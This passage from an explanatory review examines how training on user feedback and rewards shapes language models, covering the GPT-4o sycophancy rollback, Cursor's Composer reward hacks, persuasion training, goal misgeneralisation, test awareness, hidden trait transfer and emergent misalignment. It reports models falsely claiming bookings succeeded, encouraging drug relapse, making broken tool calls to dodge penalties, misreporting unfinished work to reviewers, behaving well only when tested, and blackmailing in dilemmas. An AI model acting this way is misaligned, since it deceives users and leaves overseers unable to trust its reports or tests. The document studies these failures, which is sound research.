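- Therapy: the user wants to give in to a temptation such as gambling or drugs. The model learned to encourage it.
- Bookings: the user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error. The model learned to claim success or to talk the user out of booking.
- Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of the simulated users went ahead.
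- Politics: the user asks a question that reveals a political opinion. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The original model had behaved well in nearly every case outside the advice and politics settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hard truths, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. Notes at the start of each conversation described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The others, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone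 else properly.

In one example, a man three days off methamphetamine asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users whether a small dose would help him get through a week of work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model urged him to take it. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the same model warned him against a relapse. When made to reason in writing before replying, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, so a monitor that looks for openly malicious reasoning would miss most of these cases.

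Such a small group is enough because a model that can identify its members gains reward by treating them differently. Suppose a harmful answer gains 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 point from anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone the harmful answer changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96. Giving it only to the susceptible users raises the average by 0.02. Targeting them raises the average however small the group is, although a smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

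The cue that separates susceptible users from others can be arbitrary. In one test, half the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. In another test, there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, so the model could judge users only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

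Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, but this made little difference even when it formed 75% of the total. They then used GPT-4o mini to veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from claiming false successes, but it learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o mini often failed to veto this, despite instructions that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, GPT-4o mini vetoed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

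Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity would not have revealed the problem. Scores often stayed the same after training on user feedback, and they did not change in the therapy setting when 2% of users were susceptible. Benchmark prompts rarely contain the cue that triggers the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy model much less harmful. The behaviour did spread beyond the training prompts, however, since a model trained in the advice setting also lied about bookings.

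The experiment does not show how common such behaviour would be in a real product. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, the booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting the risky choice always turned out well for the user, at least in the short term. Their result also depends on some users rewarding harmful answers and on the model being able to recognise those users. A small minority of a chatbot's users plausibly would reward such answers, and recognising them becomes easier as chatbots remember more about each person.

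### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people give to about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated with the change in hearts from real users at 0.95.

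They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

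Training on hearts made the model say goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When hearts had the highest weight in training, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

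These farewells cannot explain most of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to receive a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts, but Han and colleagues measured a 28% increase. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which they found by reading examples and using a sentiment classifier. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

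It is unclear whether users were better off. They left more hearts, but a reward model fitted to paid raters' comparisons scored the answers as less helpful. The reward model trained on hearts was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. A heart is therefore weak evidence that the medical or legal advice in a conversation was right, though it is reasonable evidence that the user enjoyed the conversation.

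### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the main reward and 2 points more on users' ratings. The flattering answer gets the higher total once the ratings have more than half the weight of the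 main reward, even though the main reward still scores it 1 point lower.

The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Both explanations are consistent with the way training amplifies raters' slight preference for responses that agree with them.

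The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured it. The results of the automated tests were generally good, as were those of a trial with a small number of users. In hands-on testing, some experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

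The user trial was a poor check on this change. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If flattery had raised the new reward during training by pleasing users, it would tend to raise the same ratings in the trial. A test of whether the model would tell users they were wrong could have produced a different result.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to:

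- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good
- let volunteers try some updates early
- give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction

The first two changes address the failed checks more directly than the last two, because volunteers who enjoy flattery may approve of it as the trial users did, and someone who relies too heavily on a flattering chatbot may keep reporting satisfaction for a long time.

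### Training on live coding sessions

Cursor has gone further in using live feedback. Its coding model, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Most of its training uses simulated sessions, but the programmer is much harder to simulate than the computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues therefore added training on real sessions, which they describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and runs tests to check that it has not become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

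The short cycle keeps the data on-policy. With older data, Jackson and colleagues say, there would be a greater risk of overoptimisation. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the training had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest and consistent with one another. Their precision is unclear because Cursor does not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards, and they would not reflect a fault that a programmer discovers months later.

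Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained a broken call, so such a call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1, failure −1 and a discarded example effectively 0, a broken call has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The Tab model learned to show nothing when a suggestion was likely to be unwelcome for the same reason, but its developers wanted that behaviour, whereas Composer's broken calls left the user without help. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples.

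The second exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer was not penalised for code it did not write. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to edit instead. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

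Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted exploit alerts developers to a flaw they can fix.

Feedback from real users has some advantages over simulated tasks. A simulated task may check only whether code passes its tests, while a programmer may delete code that passes but is clumsy or unnecessary. These deletions, along with users' complaints, reveal faults that the tests would miss. Real users also make requests that the designers of a simulation would not have thought of.

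But Cursor's own examples give the argument only limited support. The company says monitoring revealed the needless questions, and doesn't mention complaints. Users can expose an exploit only if their reactions reach the people or programs that set the reward. Broken tool calls must have annoyed some users, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have recorded their annoyance.

Monitoring has also exposed cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training in which the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use the command line and ignore its other tools. The developers watched for such habits and added rewards to correct them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a later model had to rebuild features deleted from a codebase. It once found a deleted function's signature in a leftover cache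 file, and another time it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a programming interface. AI monitoring tools helped the developers find both exploits.

To test the argument fairly, researchers would plant the same flaw in a simulated reward and a live one, then compare how long it took to detect in each. Cursor has not reported such a test. Its evidence supports using live feedback alongside monitoring, but not relying on users to do the monitoring. Unlike simulated training, live training also exposes customers to each exploit until somebody fixes it.

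### Sales, votes and attention

People who read an advertisement, a campaign message or a social media post often cannot check its claims, whereas a programmer can at least run the code. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to win over such audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 audience members with different life stories, who read two messages and chose the one they preferred.

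El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback does this and also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and original models equally.

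| Task and model | Win rate over original | False or misleading messages, before → after | Other harm, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | Populism: 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | Populism: 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | Unsafe encouragement: 1.60% → 1.86% |
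| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | Unsafe encouragement: 0.98% → 1.37% |

Harm usually rose with success, but not always. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training with either method. Qwen's sales pitches were misleading slightly more often after training, but they were hardly more persuasive. The sales percentages also represent small counts. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so Qwen's rise from 0.91% to 1.27% is an increase from about 9 misleading pitches to 13.

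The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% rise came from Llama with text feedback. In the rejection fine-tuning run, misleading pitches rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

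Deception can explain only a small part of the gain in sales. With text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that GPT-4o flagged as misleading rose by 0.32 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.93 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, more than 90% of the gain would have come from something else. In Qwen's social media posts, disinformation rose by 3.13 points and the win rate by 7.51, so false claims could have contributed more there. El and Zou did not test whether misleading messages won more often than accurate ones. If most of the gain comes from better writing, a seller might be able to remove the false claims and keep most of the gain.

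Some of the false claims were minor but would be hard for a reader to detect. A pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the article had reported at least 78. Both came from models instructed to stay truthful.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. In a sample of 20 posts, the check for unsafe encouragement missed four of the ten that human reviewers considered harmful.

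The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. In a test of Llama's sales pitches, participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience. But they said only which pitch would make them more likely to buy, and never received a product that could disappoint them. The test therefore cannot show whether real customers would punish false claims, though El and Zou acknowledge that they might.

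### Which exploits users notice

A user's reaction can discourage an exploit only if the user notices it, dislikes it, and reacts while the developer is still collecting feedback. Users notice repeated goodbyes and broken tool calls immediately. But someone whose chatbot falsely claims to have booked a hotel may give it a thumbs-up and not find out until the hotel has no room. A customer can discover on delivery that a watch case described as silicone isn't, but few readers will ever check the death toll in a news story.

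Delayed reactions can correct the reward if the developer connects them to the original answer. Suppose a false claim that a booking succeeded earns 1 point at first, an honest report of the error earns −1, and a later complaint subtracts 5 points. If a share c of the deceived users complain and the developer traces every complaint to its conversation, the false claim averages 1 − 5c points. The honest report scores higher only if more than 40% of them complain. If the developer counts only the first hour's reactions and so misses the later complaints, the false claim always scores higher.

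Copilot's count of retained characters is a delayed measure of this kind, and a seller could subtract returned goods from sales. Longer delays make the signal harder to use. Han and colleagues found it much harder to predict from a chatbot's answers whether people will keep using it than whether they will leave a heart reaction. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as coding models take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

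Users can notice a behaviour and still not object to it. The people in OpenAI's trial could see how GPT-4o was talking to them, and they liked it. The simulated therapy users also got what they wanted. Much of the harm from campaign messages falls on people who never rate anything, so even a perfectly informed and satisfied audience would not protect them.

Harmful behaviour is harder to notice when it affects fewer users. GPT-4o's flattery reached so many users that OpenAI recognised the problem within days. If a model gave harmful encouragement to only 2% of users, and they liked it, average satisfaction would rise slightly and most people who tested the product would see nothing wrong. To find the problem, a developer would have to examine highly rated conversations from different groups of users and have someone other than those users judge the advice.

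## What a model learns from a narrow reward, and how far it spreads

A model's behaviour in situations that its training didn't cover depends on what it learned from its rewards, and several different lessons can produce the same behaviour in training. For example, a model that scores well for cautious medical advice may have learned to protect patients, to satisfy its grader, or to write in a cautious style.

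### Three accounts of a trained model

There are three main accounts of what feedback training produces:

- Intended objective: the model chooses answers because they serve the designer's purpose.
- Reward: the model chooses answers because it expects them to score well.
- Rewarded habits: the model has picked up ways of answering that scored well in training, and it repeats them wherever the situation seems similar.

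A model pursues a goal, in this sense, if it adjusts its behaviour to bring the goal about as circumstances change. It need not be aware of the goal. As long as the reward is accurate and the prompts are familiar, all three accounts predict the same answers. They differ in new situations:

| New situation | Intended objective | Reward | Rewarded habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader has a flaw that never came up in training | Gives a good answer anyway | Exploits the flaw if it notices it | Exploits the flaw only if a familiar habit happens to do so |
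| The model has good reason to think nobody will score the answer | Tries as hard as before | Has no reason to try | Answers as usual |
| A familiar sign of a good answer no longer goes with quality | Ignores the sign | Follows the sign only if it still scores well | Follows the sign |

More than one of these accounts may apply to a real model, and we can seldom tell from a single exploit which ones do. For instance, Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions, which fits both the reward account and the habit account.

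Some of the confusion comes from the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which guides an agent's actions, from a success metric, which training uses to adjust the agent. Reward is a success metric by definition, but whether it also becomes a target state for the trained model is an empirical question.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it usually does not. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, and it has four premises:

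1. Reward works by changing the model. It sets the size and direction of each update, but the policy does not receive it as an input, and nothing in the algorithm requires the policy to represent it.
2. An update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, that computation is probably about rubbish and bins.
3. Training can strengthen computation about reward only if such computation is already helping to choose actions, and early in training it is not.
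4. By the time a model understands its reward, it has other aims. A capable model would avoid turning itself into a reward seeker, because it would then stop serving those aims. A robot that spent its time pressing its own reward button would put away less rubbish.

Turner concludes that a trained model will mainly pursue things that accompanied reward in training, and not the reward itself.

Training selects for high-scoring models, but those models need not aim for high scores, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours earning reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but few people make that their aim in life. Some theorems show that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest reward, but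 they assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. A learner that never tries a rewarding action may not come to pursue it, just as a person who never tries cocaine does not come to crave it.

The third premise is the weakest for language models. A base model's training text covers exams, graders and reinforcement learning, so the model can reason about what a checker will look for before any feedback training begins. If that reasoning leads to a high score, training strengthens it. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still thinks ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. The fourth premise also looks doubtful. Developers sample a language model's answers partly at random, so a reward-seeking answer may turn up and be rewarded whatever aims the model already has.

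The writer Gwern objects more broadly that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, searches ahead for the moves that it predicts are most likely to win, so an estimate of reward guides each choice directly. Gwern also believes that language models hack their rewards because they optimise reward.

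AlphaZero limits Turner's argument but does not refute it, because PPO and GRPO do not search as AlphaZero does. Reward hacking is weaker evidence of reward seeking than it appears. A coding model that writes the tests' expected outputs into its program may be seeking reward, or it may only have a habit of making tests pass. To distinguish these, an experiment has to make the model choose between finishing the task and receiving the reward. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic came close by letting models edit the code that computed their own reward, which the models did in well under 1% of trials. This fits Turner's view, although the models may also have left the code alone because they did not notice the opportunity.

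### Running past the coin

Researchers can test the accounts more cleanly in video games, where they know the reward exactly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a platform game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random reachable places. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

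This is goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was correct and the agent still learned the wrong goal. It differs from reward hacking because the agent earned less reward than it could have, and from incompetence because it crossed the new levels skilfully.

To make the difference from incompetence exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One explanation is that the agent is maximising some reward, though perhaps not the one it trained on. The other is that it is a mere device, following a fixed rule with no aim. Averaging over many possible rewards gives the probability of the path under the first explanation, and averaging over many possible rules gives it under the second. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when

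test reward is low, and P(τ if an agent) > P(τ if a device) on average

The result depends on which rewards and rules the researchers consider plausible beforehand. They calculated these probabilities explicitly only for a simple grid world, so their conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agent's behaviour.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it far more often. Suppose that an agent that only runs right happens to hit a randomly placed coin 40% of the time. On such a level it earns an average of 4 points, while an agent that seeks the coin earns 10. If 2% of levels are like this, seeking the coin earns an extra 0.12 points per level on average. If none are, both strategies earn the same, so the reward doesn't favour either. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level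 was enough to make the agent seek coins everywhere. Mazes needed more variety, as agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there unless the cheese had been placed across quite a large region during training.

When a reward does not distinguish between two goals, the agent may learn one that the designer did not choose. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not distinguished between colour and shape. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although collecting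 the extra keys only delayed its reward. Langosco and colleagues expect models to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or occurs more often.

The CoinRun result is evidence against the reward account, at least for this agent. But the agent was a small network that had never been exposed to the concept of reward, whereas a language model has. The agent also doesn't fit neatly into any account. It did not wholly ignore the coin, since it picked it up more often than an agent that could not see it would have. The policy and the value network that helped train it also learned different substitutes for the coin, with the policy moving right and the value network responding to location.

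Later work suggests that an agent can correct its goal without new rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that came to pursue the coin after it kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no reward information there. The agent used an algorithm designed for this purpose, so ordinary feedback training may not have the same effect.

### Models that recognise a test

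Language models can recognise when they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The researchers then identified a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests, so the rate without any awareness may be higher.

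*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes this to mean that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. The reward account would predict this result, but so would the habit account. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on made-up scenarios resembling one of its alignment tests. Such training could teach a model to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, without trying to pass. Subtracting the signs of a test would then remove the cue for the habit.

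Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes coding agents whose reports convince reviewers that unfinished work is complete, occasionally even when the reviewers have instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. When an agent launches another AI to review its work, its instructions sometimes make the review much less critical. The author tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to play down problems. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and look for whichever is easier to satisfy. Redwood's observations are consistent with that, but they come from one person's experience of using the models, and a habit of writing favourable reports would explain them equally well.

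A model's written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of whether it is pursuing the reward or the intended goal. A model that writes "to get a high reward, I should check the units" may only mean that it is trying to do the task well. Not mentioning the grader is also weak evidence that a model is ignoring it, especially for the newest models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

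### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the reward that caused it. In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. OpenAI reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and the increase did not seem alarming at the time.

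With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's selectable personalities, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

The system prompt explained part of this, but the reward had made it worse. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", on the same tasks. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. It was meant to encourage a playful style, but it also unintentionally favoured creature metaphors.

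Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of creatures also increased without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. One simple explanation is that the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. If training adds 0.7 to the log-odds of a creature metaphor regardless of the prompt, the odds double in both. The metaphor's frequency would then rise from 2% to about 4% in Nerdy answers, and from 0.02% to about 0.04% in ordinary ones.

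Mentions of goblins can also spread when developers use a model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, as they often do. If some high-scoring answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and its answers provide still more examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

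OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request.

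The case supports the habit account. A model that pursued reward and could tell the two conditions apart would have mentioned goblins only under the Nerdy prompt, since the mentions earned no extra reward elsewhere. Mentions with and without the prompt rose together, but OpenAI did not report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from shared parameters and how much from reused outputs.

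### Traits that survive filtering

Filtering out the creature words may not have removed everything the reused outputs carried. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write only number sequences. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on those sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

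Teachers also passed on harmful traits. A teacher that behaved badly after training on insecure code wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Its student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. In a more realistic test, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. About 8% of that student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

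Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer of this kind is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same parameters. For squared error the reason is short. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. The student's first step towards imitating them is proportional to JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two:

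Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The product is never negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher's change, whatever data it is imitating. Because J depends on the starting parameters, the argument fails when the teacher and student start from different ones. In line with this, traits in the experiments passed between copies of the same model but generally not between different models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point.

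Even then, the effect was less consistent in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and preferences for some animals did not transfer at all. Nobody has tested whether a preference for goblins does. But developers who train a new version of a model on an older version's answers often create the conditions in which transfer can occur, so checking the text for unwanted words is not enough to show that the data are safe.

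### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

More serious habits can spread too. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that did not mention security, each answered with insecure code and no comment. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time. It also changed in ways unrelated to programming. Some of its answers recommended illegal acts, praised the Nazis or declared that AI should enslave humans.

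To measure this, Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to judge how harmful the answers were and discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. With GPT-4.1, a more capable model, the rate rose to about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. They chose the questions to reveal it, so the percentages do not show how often such a model would cause harm in ordinary use.

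In the most informative comparison, the model was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in each example explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This training did not produce the broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

Simple odds show why training on insecure code might change a model's general character. Suppose a well-meaning assistant would answer an ordinary request with insecure code 2% of the time, and a malicious one 80% of the time. The malicious assistant is then 40 times as likely to produce each training example. If the user has asked for insecure code, both assistants would supply it, so the example gives almost no evidence about which one wrote it. The model can change in this way without doing the calculation, if strengthening a general character that fits every example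 is easier than learning thousands of separate flaws.

Studies of the models' internal activity support this idea. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature in this activity. Training on insecure code strengthens the feature, which then also appears when the user asks about topics other than code. Other researchers reduced the misbehaviour by suppressing such patterns of activity. Base models without safety training also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on undoing safety training.

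This was supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, without a reward, so it cannot show whether models pursue reward. The result is still relevant to feedback training because a flawed reward can also reinforce bad answers thousands of times. Betley and colleagues cite similar results for misleading advice on medicine, law, finance and security. They also cite *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), in which training on reward hacks in harmless tasks led to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. That experiment is closer to what a faulty grader would teach. However, most of the datasets were at least partly written by AI models. When another team used incorrect answers written by people, the broad misalignment came with a lot of incoherence, so part of the misalignment may have been general damage to the model.

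### Good behaviour that spreads, and some that does not

Good lessons might spread too. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can get its way by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did these things. The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training, nearly all of it ordinary conversation, had not taught the models how to behave as agents, so they relied on what they had learned from internet text, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

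They first trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted temptation, but this helped surprisingly little. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour across the three kinds of dilemma.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
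| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row's examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that resembled the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. The improvement depended on a step before training, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Training on the same topic without that step gave a rate of 19%, hardly better than with no training.

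Training on text without conversations also helped. A model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after the researchers trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, few of which resembled the dilemmas. In another test, such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the researchers had chosen tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so this does not show that the improvements would survive a reward that favoured cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

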